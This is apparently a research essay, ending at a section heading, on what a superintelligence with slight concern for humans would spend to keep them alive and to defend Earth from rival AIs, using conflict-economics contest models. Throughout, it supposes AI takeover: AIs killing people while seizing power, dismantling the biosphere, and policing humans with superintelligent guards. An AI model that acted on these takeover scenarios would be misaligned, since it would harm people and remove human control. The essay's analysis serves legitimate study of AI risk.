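# What it would cost an AI to protect humans from other AIs, compared with keeping them alive

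## The claim that humans are cheap to keep, and the costs it leaves out

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every field. Researchers who study the risks of AI have long argued about what would happen to people if superintelligences that didn't share human goals came to control most of the energy and matter within reach. Some expect humans to die, mostly as a side effect of industry so extensive that it leaves them nowhere to live. Others reply that humans need very little. A human body runs on about as much power as an incandescent light bulb, all of humanity lives on one small planet, and an AI that controlled a solar system could leave that planet alone and lose little. If so, even faint concern for humans would be enough to save them.

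That reply is easiest to follow if there is only one AI. Suppose instead that there are several, all far more powerful than humanity and with different goals. One of them, the caring AI, gives some weight, perhaps very little, to the survival and welfare of humans. Another, the rival AI, gives humans no weight and could use or damage what they live on. The caring AI can choose to leave Earth alone, but it can't make that choice for the rival, and the resources needed to stop the rival may be unrelated to the small amount humans consume. So whether keeping humans alive takes few resources depends on whether the estimate includes protecting them from other AIs.

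### Earth's share of the sunlight

The best-known version of the sum starts from the Sun. A civilisation that wanted as much energy as possible could build a Dyson swarm, a very large number of collectors around the Sun that capture most of its light. Earth would need only the light that falls on it now. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc of area πR², where R is its radius, about 6.4 million metres. By the time sunlight reaches Earth it has spread over a sphere of area 4πd², where d is the distance to the Sun, about 150 billion metres. Earth's share is one area divided by the other:

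πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

This is one part in 2.2 billion, or some 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts out of the Sun's 3.8 × 10²⁶.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, calculates in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that leaving a hole in the swarm so that sunlight reaches Earth would cost the owner 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its income. The same share of the French luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Yudkowsky argues that Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he can afford to. Humans couldn't count on buying the sunlight either, because a superintelligence could make more out of it than they could. Yudkowsky compares people in that position to the horses that went to the glue factory once cars arrived.

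*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* disputes a narrow claim, common among enthusiasts for fast AI development, that superintelligences would leave Earth alone simply because the Solar System is big. An AI with no interest in humans would gain very slightly by capturing the sunlight that reaches Earth, so it would do so. For an AI that did want humans alive, Yudkowsky thinks the size of the Solar System would hardly matter, since 800 gigawatts would run all eight billion human bodies at 100 watts each. That is about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight already falling on Earth. Some readers objected to the essay's comparison of AI to the billionaire Bernard Arnault. One commenter noted that Arnault has given something like $100 million to charity, and another that humans would be asking to keep what they already have, which most people grant more readily than a gift.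 Both objections matter only if the AI resembles a person who cares a little, and Yudkowsky and the critics agree that such an AI could spare the energy.

The $77 is a minimum, and a real swarm might have to give up much more. Collectors closer to the Sun than Earth orbit faster, taking 88 days at Mercury's distance against Earth's 365, so a hole in the pattern of collectors would drift out of line with Earth within hours. *Welfare biology and AI*, an essay on what superintelligence might mean for wild animals, describes two ways around this. Collectors with thrusters could move aside whenever they were about to pass in front of Earth, which keeps the loss near 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ but requires an engine on every craft. Or the builder could keep collectors out of the whole band that the line from Sun to Earth sweeps through in a year. The band runs all the way around the sphere and is as wide as Earth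 looks from the Sun, an angle of 2R/d or about 0.005 degrees. Its share of the sphere's area is R/d, about 4 × 10⁻⁵ or one part in 25,000, which raises Arnault's $77 to about $7 million.

Even the ring treats the Sun as a point, though the Sun is more than a hundred times as wide as Earth. Through a slit 0.005 degrees wide at Mercury's distance, people on Earth would see only a thin strip of the Sun and get less than one per cent of their normal daylight. A slit wide enough to show them the whole disc would take up about 0.7 per cent of the sphere, which is $1.2 billion on Arnault's scale. Most of the light escaping through that slit would miss Earth, and a second layer of collectors farther out could catch it, so the final loss might be far smaller. Collectors in free orbit would also cross Earth's orbital plane twice a lap, because every such orbit lies in a plane through the Sun's centre.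 To keep the ring empty, the collectors would have to hover on the pressure of sunlight or time their crossings.

None of these figures is ruinous, but they span seven orders of magnitude, and that range matters because the argument is about very small numbers. An AI willing to give up a billionth of its income for humans could leave the hole that moves with Earth, but not the ring.

### The price of a delay

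Sunlight becomes the issue only once someone is building a swarm of solar collectors. Before then, the AIs are on Earth, and sparing humans mainly slows them down. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that an AI could boil off the oceans to cool its computers and turn rock and metal into probes. An AI that leaves these alone grows more slowly, and because the universe is expanding, the delay puts more distant galaxies permanently out of its reach.

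Keeping Earth's climate liveable would delay an AI's growth because its industry would give off heat. *Welfare biology and AI* calculates that extra heat equal to one per cent of the sunlight Earth absorbs, about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ watts, would warm the planet by about 0.7 K. That much heat is roughly a hundred times the power humanity uses today. An AI that wanted a liveable climate would have to keep its industry on Earth near that level and expand further only in space, while an indifferent AI could keep expanding on Earth until the oceans boiled.

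Soares argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an indifferent AI would take both the Sun and the living world, since both hold energy it could use. Recalling a calculation from memory, he put the energy in a square metre of living things at about ten days' worth of the sunlight that falls on it. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano guessed in a comment replying to him that killing everyone would eventually leave an AI with between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. He thought keeping Earth fit for humans would delay an AI by "more like a month than a year", and that the energy in the biosphere was negligible compared with the effect of that delay. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, similarly estimated that the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year, and would lose the AIs well under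 a billionth of the resources they would eventually reach.

A month's delay would forfeit only a tiny fraction of what an AI could ever use, because nearly all of it lies outside the Solar System and the stock within reach shrinks only over billions of years. If that stock shrank by one part in ten billion each year, a month's delay would forfeit about one part in 120 billion, and a full year's delay would forfeit less than a billionth. So the conclusion holds even if the estimated number of weeks is far off. Greenblatt makes exceptions for an AI to which a month now matters far more than its share of the long run, and for AIs racing each other, when a few days may decide who gets what. Neither he nor Christiano models how fast the industry would grow, and both present their estimates as informed guesses.

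### Concern, and what it would pay

An AI would give up even a billionth of its resources to keep humans alive only if it had some wish to do so, and the same writers disagree about whether it would. Soares thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as solving the entire problem of aligning AI with human values. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares add that a stray preference for "free people getting what they want" would be one among millions and that the others would distort it, so the AI might keep humans it had edited to its taste, or hold them for ever to the values of the 2020s. Christiano finds such confidence in indifference unwarranted, because preferences form messily and there are many ways to care slightly about the civilisation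 that made you. He adds that humans would spend far more than a trillionth of their resources, which for the whole species is about $100 a year, on all sorts of things, including the fair treatment of fictional characters. Greenblatt puts the chance that AIs would intrinsically care enough to spend more than one ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive at about 35 per cent. He also gives about 75 per cent to trade supplying the motive, with aliens for instance, provided the AIs take such trade seriously and nobody offers more for a different outcome. All of this rests on theories of how minds acquire their goals, which nobody has yet been able to test on a superintelligence.

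An AI that cares slightly about humans may still give up nothing to keep them alive. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes compared this to a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents, and who fills the whole basket with peaches instead of giving apples one per cent of it. A billionth of the reachable universe may be an entire galaxy, and an AI that would rather have humans than not might still prefer the galaxy. Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he meant a willingness to give up the billionth when the choice comes. He thinks people have this willingness, because even those who strictly weigh benefits against harms would mostly not kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy.

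The commenter is right that the first kind of concern does nothing for humans, and Greenblatt is right that the second kind is coherent. For a question about cost, the useful quantity is a caring AI's willingness to pay, C, meaning the most it would give up to keep humans safe. C may be a fixed share of the AI's wealth, in which case it grows as the AI gets richer. It may equally be a fixed sum, in which case an AI that becomes a thousand times richer will be willing to give up no more for humans than before.

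### Four costs

The phrase "keeping humans alive" covers four separate costs that an AI might bear. *Upkeep cost* is what it takes to feed, power and house humans, including the sunlight and matter left to them. *Restraint cost* is what the AI loses by not using Earth for its own purposes, mainly through slower growth. *Policing cost* is what it takes to make sure that humans pose no threat. *Protection cost* is what it takes to stop other AIs from seizing or wrecking what humans need.

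These categories can overlap, since a ring of sensors around Earth might watch people and also look out for attackers. Most cases can be sorted by asking which resources the caring AI would still have to spend if every other AI vanished. Those go to upkeep, restraint and policing, and the rest go to protection.

Soares argued that a humanity that had just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real problem for the first. He thought it would be easier to take humans apart than to monitor all of them forever, closely enough to catch a secret project whose members were doing their best to evade the monitoring. Carl Shulman, a researcher who said he agreed with Christiano's comment "approximately in full", replied in the same thread that an AI could assign several superintelligent police to every human. He added that the police could also staff the human habitat, and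 that they would not use much energy compared with the humans' own metabolism.

A rough calculation supports Shulman. If each person had ten guards drawing a kilowatt apiece, the guards would together use a hundred times as much power as that person's body. For eight billion people, that comes to 8 × 10¹³ watts, about two parts in ten trillion of the Sun's output. Christiano likewise thought that a moderately advanced civilisation could bring the chance of serious trouble from humans below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

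Soares and Shulman can still both be right. Soares compared killing humans with keeping them alive for an AI that has no reason to prefer living humans. Such an AI would choose whichever option takes fewer resources, however small the difference. Shulman estimated the resources needed to keep humans alive. That amount is tiny once the AI is far ahead, so an AI with any real willingness to spend resources on humans would keep them alive. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on how humans might survive without power, likewise says that survival takes few resources when the AIs' advantage over any danger from humans is strong enough. Early on it may not be. Greenblatt expects that an AI only somewhat stronger than humanity might find it expedient to kill a great many people while taking power, and that very slight concern for them would not stop it. Policing humans takes the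 most resources at the start and fewer as the AI's advantage over them grows.

### One AI, two AIs, and a shadow

A caring AI with no equals, which leaves Earth its light, accepts the delay and monitors the inhabitants, needs no resources to protect them from other AIs. The total it gives up depends almost entirely on how it handles the sunlight, and ranges from below a billionth of its resources to something under one per cent if it builds a crude swarm. This is the case in which the claim that humans are cheap to keep holds. Protection would become necessary only if the AI's policing failed and some group of humans secretly built a second superintelligence, which would be a far more capable opponent than the humans themselves.

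Suppose there is a second AI, equally strong and indifferent to humans. Feeding people takes the same resources as before, but the first AI's restraint protects them much less. If the caring AI doesn't boil the oceans, the rival still can. If it leaves a gap in its solar collectors so that sunlight reaches Earth, the rival can fill the gap with its own. The rival could take whatever the caring AI gives up for the humans' sake, which adds to its reasons to attack. The resources needed to protect humans therefore depend on what the rival can do, however little it takes to keep them alive.

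The caring AI could use force against the threat or bargain with it. One commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* imagined several AIs agreeing to divide the universe, along with the gains from dismantling the biosphere, and forgetting to include humanity in the talks. If one of those AIs cares about humans, it can bring them in, and whatever it gives up elsewhere in exchange for Earth is a cost of protection, as weapons would be. Greenblatt comes close to this case in one sentence, where he writes that if only some AIs want fast industrial expansion, it will happen anyway unless the AIs coordinate or others are "actively fighting" the ones that expand. He does not estimate what the fighting would cost.

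A rival AI can also ruin Earth by blocking its sunlight, even if it only wants energy and gives Earth no thought. If it builds a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun at Mercury's distance, the fraction of daylight Earth loses is about the fraction of the sphere at that distance that the collectors cover. *Welfare biology and AI* follows a design by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg in which machines take Mercury apart over 31 years and each batch of collectors powers the making of the next. Daylight on Earth hardly changes for 27 years, then falls by a few per cent in the next year. Nearly all the loss comes in the last two or three years, and the land surface then freezes within months.

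Collectors placed beyond Earth's orbit would not shade the planet, but they would warm up and radiate heat. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, found that only a swarm of solar cells extending beyond Earth's orbit could let life persist while keeping the cells cool enough to work well. Even that swarm would heat Earth, and Thompson, in *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*, gives the rise for large spheres as 140 K. A partial sphere at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun would collect four per cent of the Sun's power and warm Earth by less than 3 K. An AI that cared about humans could, with some effort, direct the heat of its own collectors away from Earth, but it would have no such control over a rival's collectors.

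Restoring sunlight that a rival has blocked counts as protection by the test of the vanished AIs, since without the rival there would be no shadow. It looks like upkeep because nobody has attacked anyone and people lack only sunlight. The caring AI could replace the light with its own mirrors or lamps. Replacing all of it takes the same 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts as before, but the energy must now come from the part of the Sun's output that the caring AI controls. If it controls a thousandth, it would use 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ of its supply. Shelters for the people alone would need far less. The caring AI could instead compensate the rival for leaving a gap. A rival that only wants energy would lose little, between the $77 and the $1.2 billion on Arnault's scale, and should accept slightly more than its loss. Protection from careless neighbours may therefore require not much more than the value of the sunlight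 itself. That reasoning fails if the rival wants Earth in particular, or learns how much the caring AI would give and asks for all of it.

### What the cheap estimates price

The published figures sort as follows.

| Estimate | Size | Cost it prices |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: a hole in the swarm for Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output | upkeep |
| Yudkowsky: power for all human bodies | 800 gigawatts | upkeep |
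| *Welfare biology and AI*: an open ring | 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the swarm | upkeep |
| Christiano: what an AI gains by killing humans | a billionth to a trillionth of resources | upkeep and restraint |
| Greenblatt: delay from sparing humans | probably under a month; well under a billionth of resources | restraint |
| Shulman: several AI police per human | not large next to human metabolism | policing |
| Christiano: keeping humans from causing serious trouble | much less than a trillionth of resources | policing |

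The right-hand column does not include protection, though these writers do consider conflict. Christiano ranks it as the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. He explains that conflict changes the calculation because a few days' head start gains AIs as a whole almost nothing, but can win one AI a much larger share and leave the others with less. But he is describing AIs that strip Earth in order to win, so his point is that an AI would give up more by holding back. An AI that cared about humans and held back anyway would still face an opponent that had not, and his estimate of a billionth includes nothing for dealing with that opponent.

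Shulman's account of the police has the same gap. He describes them as more copies of the "impregnable" machinery found everywhere else in the AIs' society. The word is fair when the threat comes from humans, because the guards are superintelligent and the people they guard are not, but the guards have no such advantage over another superintelligence.

Soares thinks a single AI could gain a decisive lead quickly, so he does not expect drawn-out fights over resources. An AI without rivals would have nobody to protect humans from, so on his view leaving out defense hardly matters. Other commenters in the thread doubted that one AI would end up in charge. If they are right, Earth's small size no longer determines how many resources an AI would need to protect humans. The planet and its people limit what upkeep, restraint and policing require, which is support for a fixed number of people, a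 fixed amount of sunlight and a few weeks of forgone growth. The defense needed against a rival AI also depends on how much that rival is prepared to send.

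## How much defence makes an attack on Earth not worth its cost

A caring AI can deter a rival AI that weighs losses against gains by making an attack on Earth use up more resources than it brings in. However rich the rival is, an attack can't bring in more than Earth is worth to it. A rival that controlled half the Sun's output could send an enormous force, but it wouldn't use that much for so small a gain, so the caring AI doesn't have to match everything the rival could send.

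### Turning spending into a chance of winning

Economists who study conflict describe a fight with a *contest function*, a formula that turns what each side spends into its chance of winning. In *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) define conflict as any dealing in which the parties pay for inputs that work against one another, rather than together as in a factory. That covers lawsuits and lobbying as well as war. The economist Gordon Tullock proposed the most widely used formula in 1980 for groups lobbying for government favours. In his formula, the odds depend on the ratio of the two sides' spending. Sides that spend equally win equally often, and a side that spends three times as much as the other wins three times in four.

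An attacker and a defender may get different value for their money. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, allow for this by giving the two outlays different weights. Let the rival spend *a* on the attack and the caring AI spend *d* on defence. Dividing through by the attacker's weight leaves a single number, θ, the defence effectiveness, which is how many units of attack one unit of defence offsets. The attack then succeeds with probability

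a / (a + θd)

If θ = 1, a unit of defence cancels a unit of attack, but if θ = 1/1000, the defender needs a thousand units of defence for each unit of attack to have an even chance.

This formula is convenient, but it can also be derived from a few axioms, as Skaperdas showed in *Contest success functions* (1996). The main axiom is that the odds between two parties don't depend on anyone else's weapons. The formula also follows if each side's strength in a fight is its outlay multiplied by a certain kind of random factor, and the stronger side wins. Still, when Garfinkel and Skaperdas surveyed the field, they knew of no one who had estimated such a function from real fighting.

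If *d* is zero, even the smallest attack is certain to succeed. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, thought this unreasonable in many human struggles, because a victor has to work to find and extract the spoils even when nobody resists. The assumption is more plausible when a superintelligence attacks people. A caring AI that keeps people alive but does nothing to defend them leaves them open to any rival that makes a slight effort.

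### Where an attack stops paying

Suppose that the defence is already in place and the rival can see it. Write V for the prize value, which is what a successful attack would be worth to the rival. By spending *a*, it can expect to gain

V × a / (a + θd) − a

One more unit of attack improves its chance of winning and costs one unit, so the net return on that unit is

Vθd / (a + θd)² − 1

The bracket grows with *a*, so each unit buys less than the one before it, and the first unit is the best bargain of all. Setting *a* to zero gives the return on that first unit, V/θd − 1. If θd is at least as large as V, even the first unit loses money and no attack of any size can pay. A rival that counts costs therefore stays away once

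d ≥ V/θ

This condition does not depend on the rival's total wealth. Even a rival that has enough resources to overwhelm the defence would end up with less than if it had not attacked.

When the defence d is smaller than V/θ, the rival increases its spending on the attack until another unit would return no more than it uses, which happens at a = √(Vθd) − θd. Earth's chance of surviving is then √(θd/V), so a defence one quarter the size of V/θ gives it an even chance. The rival never does best by spending more than V/4, whatever the caring AI spends on defence. A rival with less than V/4 may therefore be unable to attack as hard as it would like, but wealth beyond V/4 doesn't make the attack any larger.

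### How much safety slight concern would buy

The caring AI doesn't have to buy complete safety. If its willingness to pay for their safety is C, a 30 per cent chance that humans survive is worth 30 per cent of C to it. It chooses *d* to make the following as large as possible:

C√(θd/V) − d

One more unit of defence raises the first term by (C/2)√(θ/Vd), which shrinks as the defence grows. At d = V/θ, the level that keeps the rival away, the last unit is worth only θC/2V. The AI goes that far only if this is at least 1, which means

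C ≥ 2V/θ

Otherwise it stops at d = θC²/4V, and Earth survives with probability θC/2V.

The 2 in the condition means that some AIs would prefer full protection to none but still not choose it. If C is one and a half times V/θ, for example, a complete defence is better for the AI than leaving Earth undefended, but it does better still by spending a little over half as much and accepting a one in four chance that Earth falls.

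As defence becomes harder, the AI's spending first rises and then falls. When θ falls from a high level, the AI spends more, until its outlay reaches half of C. If θ falls further, it spends less and less, because each unit adds so little safety. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, by Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, finds a similar pattern in a model of two states. As attackers gain an advantage, the states need more arms to keep the peace, but once war is unavoidable and offence has the advantage, a further shift towards offence makes them arm less. A small budget for defending Earth could therefore mean either that Earth is safe or that the AI has largely given up defending it.

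So concern for humans has two thresholds. An AI with no rivals will keep people alive if C covers upkeep and restraint. If there is a rival nearby, humans are fully safe only if what remains of C after upkeep and restraint is at least 2V/θ. An AI between the two thresholds would provide for people's upkeep but wouldn't spend enough on defence to make them fully safe from a rival.

All this assumes that the caring AI can commit itself first. If the two sides have to choose at the same moment, neither can respond to the other's choice. The rival spends until Vθd = (a + θd)², and the caring AI until Cθa = (a + θd)². Together these give a/d = V/C, so the two spend in proportion to what they have at stake, and Earth survives with probability θC/(V + θC). For θ = 1 that is

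C / (C + V)

If both AIs arm at the same time, no finite amount of concern makes Earth certain to be safe. Hirshleifer pointed out that peace is never an equilibrium here, because if neither side armed, either could win everything by arming even slightly. An AI with C = 2V could make Earth completely safe by arming first, but has only a two-in-three chance of protecting it if it arms at the same time as the rival.

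If the AI cares very little about humans, arming first makes them less safe instead of safer. When C is a tenth of V, Earth's chance of survival is 5 per cent if the AI moves first and 9 per cent if the AI and the attacker move at the same time. In this range a bigger shield provokes a bigger attack, so an AI that foresees the response builds a smaller shield and does better by its own values.

When C equals V and θ is 1, the order of moves makes no difference and each side spends a quarter of V. *Contests with sequential moves* (2024) describes a 2009 laboratory experiment by Fonseca in which evenly matched people invested as much when they moved in turn as when they moved at the same time. This gives the arithmetic some support, but not in the case that matters most here, where the stakes are very unequal.

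### Earth's sunlight as the prize

In this example, V is the sunlight that reaches Earth, 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. V could be much larger if a rival wanted other things from Earth. We measure defence in the same unit, as a permanent claim on the Sun's output, and assume for now that defences last as long as the sunlight does. One caring AI holds half the Sun's output and another holds a millionth.

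| Caring AI's holding | θ | Defence that keeps the rival away, as a share of the holding | Willingness to pay needed, as a share of the holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the Sun's output | 1 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Half the Sun's output | 1/1000 | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| A millionth | 1 | 0.045 per cent | 0.09 per cent |
| A millionth | 1/1000 | 45 per cent | 90 per cent |

For the rich AI, protecting humans takes about as small a share of its resources as the well-known estimates for keeping them alive. Even if attack is a thousand times as effective as defence, the rich AI uses less than a millionth of its resources. In that case, the poor AI would have to commit nearly half of its resources, and it would do so only if it were willing to give up nine-tenths of them.

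Now suppose each AI is willing to give up a millionth of what it holds. The rich one keeps Earth completely safe if θ is 1, and gives it a 56 per cent chance of surviving if θ is 1/1000. The poor one's millionth is 3.8 × 10¹⁴ watts. That is more than 400 times the power all human bodies use, and enough to grow everyone's food under lamps even if only one per cent of the light ended up as food. But used for defence, it gives Earth only about a 0.1 per cent chance of surviving if θ is 1, and about one in a million if θ is 1/1000.

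The rival's share of the Sun's output doesn't affect any of these figures, whether it is a thousandth or nearly half. But if the caring AI's share falls from a half to a millionth, the same defence takes up 500,000 times as large a fraction of its resources. Humans should therefore fear a rival's growth mostly because it might take resources from their protector. Even that matters less if C is a fixed amount, because an AI with few resources would then offer as much as one with many, until it ran out.

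Wealth matters more when everything is at stake, not only Earth. Garfinkel and Skaperdas model two parties fighting over everything they produce. If the parties are equally productive, they put the same amount into weapons even when one is richer, which Hirshleifer called the paradox of power. With the simple ratio formula, this holds only until the poorer party has a third as much as the richer one, at which point it is putting everything it has into weapons. A caring AI that had to fight for its own survival as well as Earth's could reach that limit long before its wealth fell to a millionth of its rival's.

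### When the sum goes wrong

The result holds only if the rival weighs V against its costs. A rival that ignores costs, or attacks to extract a ransom, may not stop at V/θ, in which case its wealth matters again. θ also may not be constant. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argue that in some kinds of conflict the balance favours attackers at low levels of investment and defenders at high ones, so doubling both sides' spending can change the odds.

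The shape of the contest function matters too. Many versions raise each outlay to a power *m*, which measures how decisive an advantage in spending is. The calculations above use m = 1. If *m* is below 1, the first small outlay on attack brings a very large return, so the rival always spends something on attack. With m = ½ and θ = 1, a rival facing a defence worth V spends about 9 per cent of V on attack and wins 23 per cent of the time. Ten times the defence cuts the rival's chance of winning to about 4 per cent.

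If *m* is above 1, small attacks are hopeless and the caring AI can deter the rival with a smaller defence. With θ = 1, it needs a defence between V/2 and V, with the minimum at *m* = 2. Hirshleifer noted that as *m* grows without limit, the formula turns into the Lanchester model of combat, in which the larger force always wins. The defence needed for complete deterrence then returns to V. So V is a fair estimate for decisive fights, but too low for conflicts in which a small raid has a real chance.

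Hirshleifer also proposed a formula in which the odds depend on the difference between what the two sides spend, instead of the ratio. He thought it suited wars with refuges and poor information, where a side that doesn't fight can still keep something. In one of his examples, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first spends about 66 and the second spends nothing, which leaves the second a 6.7 per cent chance of winning. Under the ratio formula, the second side would fight and have a 20 per cent chance. If the difference formula fits better, an AI that cares a little about humans may not put up even a token defence.

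The caring AI also has to know V. If it builds a defence for a rival that values Earth at V and meets one that values it at 4V, that rival attacks and wins half the time. In the basic model in *The fragility of deterrence in conflicts* (Denter and Sisak, 2015), deterrence always works when each state knows how much the other has at stake. The chances of deterrence fall rapidly when states are unsure of each other's resolve, and when resolve can take any value in a range, deterrence survives only under fairly extreme conditions. A caring AI can respond by building for the highest V it thinks plausible, but the resources it needs rise in proportion to that V.

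A defence must be visible beforehand to discourage an attack, though a hidden one could still defeat it. It must also stay in place, so the caring AI has to keep replacing what wears out, while the rival bears the cost of an attack only once. If a shield loses one per cent a year, and the AI counts next year's resources as worth one per cent less than this year's, replacements double the cost of keeping it for ever. A more patient AI loses less from a short delay, but a shield that wears out costs it more. If it discounts the future by only a hundredth of a per cent a year, replacements multiply the cost about a hundredfold, which would raise the poor AI's 0.045 per cent to about 4.5 per cent.

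### Blocking an attack or punishing it

So far the caring AI has relied on *denial*, which means making an attack likely to fail. It could also rely on *punishment*, which means making the attacker suffer for it afterwards. *Deterrence and Defense* (Snyder, 1961) was an early attempt to combine deterring an attack and defending against one in a single theory. In January 1954 the American secretary of state John Foster Dulles gave the impression that any aggression would bring heavy nuclear retaliation. Three months later he settled on a milder rule, that the "probable hurt" had only to "outbalance the probable gain" (Forsyth, 2016).

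Dulles's rule fits into the formula. Suppose an attack brings retaliation with probability *r*, and the rival loses H if it does. Against a defence d no larger than V/θ, the most an attack can gain before any retaliation is (√V − √(θd))². The rival stays away if rH is at least that much. With no shield, rH has to reach V, but with a quarter of the full shield V/θ, it only has to reach V/4. A modest shield and a modest threat can therefore together deter an attack that either alone could deter only at full strength. Threats may also take few resources when shields take many, because weapons that easily wreck Earth might just as easily wreck the rival's own collectors.

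A threat works only if the rival believes it, and a rival has reason to doubt that an AI with only slight concern for humans would retaliate. Once an attack has killed the humans, retaliation won't bring them back, and an AI that valued them at a millionth of its wealth would save resources by doing nothing. Zagare (2023), in *Double deterrence*, calls a defender submissive if it would rather give in than fight. In his analysis, nothing stops a determined challenger from moving against such a defender. The caring AI could make its threat believable by building weapons that fire automatically, or it could have its own reasons for looking resolute.

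During the Cold War, the economist Thomas Schelling argued that the United States had to defend California partly because giving it up would persuade the Soviet Union that it could have Oregon and Maine as well (cited in Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2025, *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*). An AI with property of its own to guard might retaliate over Earth for the same reason, and might then spend more than C. But Schelling also said that nobody doubted America would defend California, while Frenchmen doubted that it would fire missiles for France. Earth looks more like France, since a rival could believe that the caring AI would fight for its own computers but not for the humans.

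A rival could also test the threat in small steps, perhaps by taking half a per cent of Earth's sunlight and then another half per cent. Schelling's answer was a tripwire, a line beyond which the response is certain. Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe Wolitzky's result that such a line can hold with little risk of conflict if the signs of a crossing are clear, both sides see them, and both care enough about the future. If only the defender sees the evidence, it will be tempted to let doubtful cases pass, and deterrence breaks down. Satellites or sensors that both AIs trust might therefore protect Earth with fewer resources than additional weapons would.

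Weapons that can retaliate can also attack, so the rival may begin to fear for itself. A shield that can't threaten anybody gives it little reason to. *Deterrence in contests* (2013) proves that, in a very general class of contests, the contestants can't reliably deter one another, and that deterrence generally requires fighting to be destructive. *Swords or Plowshares?* (Grossman and Kim, 1995) treats fortifications separately from offensive weapons and examines equilibria in which nobody builds offensive weapons and all property is secure. Relying on retaliation may save resources on shields, but it requires weapons that could threaten the rival.

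### More than one rival

Suppose several rivals each want Earth's sunlight. Tullock's formula works for any number of contestants: each one's chance of winning is what it spends divided by the total, which includes θd. The first unit any rival spends still returns V/θd. A defence that deters one rival therefore deters a hundred, provided they all value Earth at V and face the same defence.

If the defence is weaker, the number of rivals matters. At a quarter of full strength, it has a 50 per cent chance of holding against one rival, 37 per cent against two and close to 25 per cent against a crowd. Uncertainty about V makes the number of rivals matter even at full strength, because the caring AI has to deter whichever rival values Earth most. If each rival's V could be anything from zero to twice the average, the highest V among nine rivals would have an expected value of 1.8 times the average.

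A coalition that takes the sunlight and divides it has only V to share, so stopping it takes no more defence than stopping a single attacker. The defence does have to grow if the members' gains add up, for instance because one wants the light, another the metals and a third the oceans. If they can make binding agreements to share the costs, they will attack whenever their combined gains justify it, and ten members who each gain V could require a defence of 10V/θ. The same could happen without any agreement if attacks from ten directions each tied down a separate part of the shield, since interceptors busy with one attacker can't stop another.

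A force that can retaliate may avoid this problem. Suppose the caring AI can punish only one attacker, but severely. It publishes a ranked list of its rivals and promises to strike the highest-ranked one that attacks. The first rival on the list is certain to be punished if it attacks, so it stays out. The second can foresee this and expects to be punished if it attacks, so it stays out too. The same reasoning applies to every rival on the list, so a single force deters them all without being used. This fails if the rivals can bind themselves to compensate whichever of them is hit. The punishment then has to outweigh the coalition's combined gain, just as a shield would.

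Studies of nuclear strategy give mixed evidence on whether a second enemy makes deterrence harder. Zagare modelled a defender facing a primary challenger and a second one that reacts to what the first does. The second challenger's motives made a significant difference in only four of the 36 combinations of the players' motives. If the defender was willing to fight, the status quo held whatever the challengers wanted. But Zagare counts a defender as willing only if it would rather fight both challengers than give in to the first, and a second enemy makes that preference harder to sustain.

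Others expect the force itself to grow. In *Requirements for Nuclear Deterrence and Arms Control in a Two-Nuclear-Peer Environment* (Weaver and Woolf, 2024), Greg Weaver argues that deterring Russia and China at once may take more than the 1,550 deployed warheads that the New START treaty allowed the United States. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) likewise wants a nuclear force that could achieve its objectives against both countries, in turn or together, if deterrence failed. A caring AI that fires its weapons at one rival can't threaten the next with them, so it needs a reserve if it expects deterrence to fail occasionally.

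Another weakness of punishment, which shields don't share, is that the caring AI has to know whom to punish. If ten rivals are equally suspect and it picks one at random, the guilty one faces a one-in-ten chance of punishment, so H has to be ten times as large. Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe a model by Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky in which, when one potential attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less. The others then have less to fear, so they become more aggressive too. In that model, blaming the wrong attacker can do more harm than missing the attack, because the defender also becomes slower to act on evidence against the one it wrongly blamed.

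More rivals can also make Earth less tempting. Rasmusen studied contests in which the winner must then face new challengers, and found that this prospect can deter the first attack. Suppose a rival that captured Earth's sunlight would at once have to defend it against another that values it equally. With θ = 1, it would put V/4 into defence and keep the sunlight half the time, for an expected gain of V/4, so a quarter of the usual shield would deter it. With θ = 1/1000, the sunlight would be so hard to hold that capturing it would be worth only V/4000, and the shield needed to deter the rival would again be V/4, instead of 1000V. This reduction applies only to a prize that the winner has to stay and guard, not to metals that it can carry off before anyone else arrives.

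## What Earth is worth to a rival, early and late

So far V, the value of the prize, has counted only the sunlight that reaches Earth. A rival AI might also want the planet's rock and metal, or the factories and power stations on it, and either could be worth far more than the light. Their value also changes as industry grows. The defence needed to make an attack unprofitable might take a fifth of a caring AI's resources at one time and a billionth a few decades later.

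### Light, rock and position

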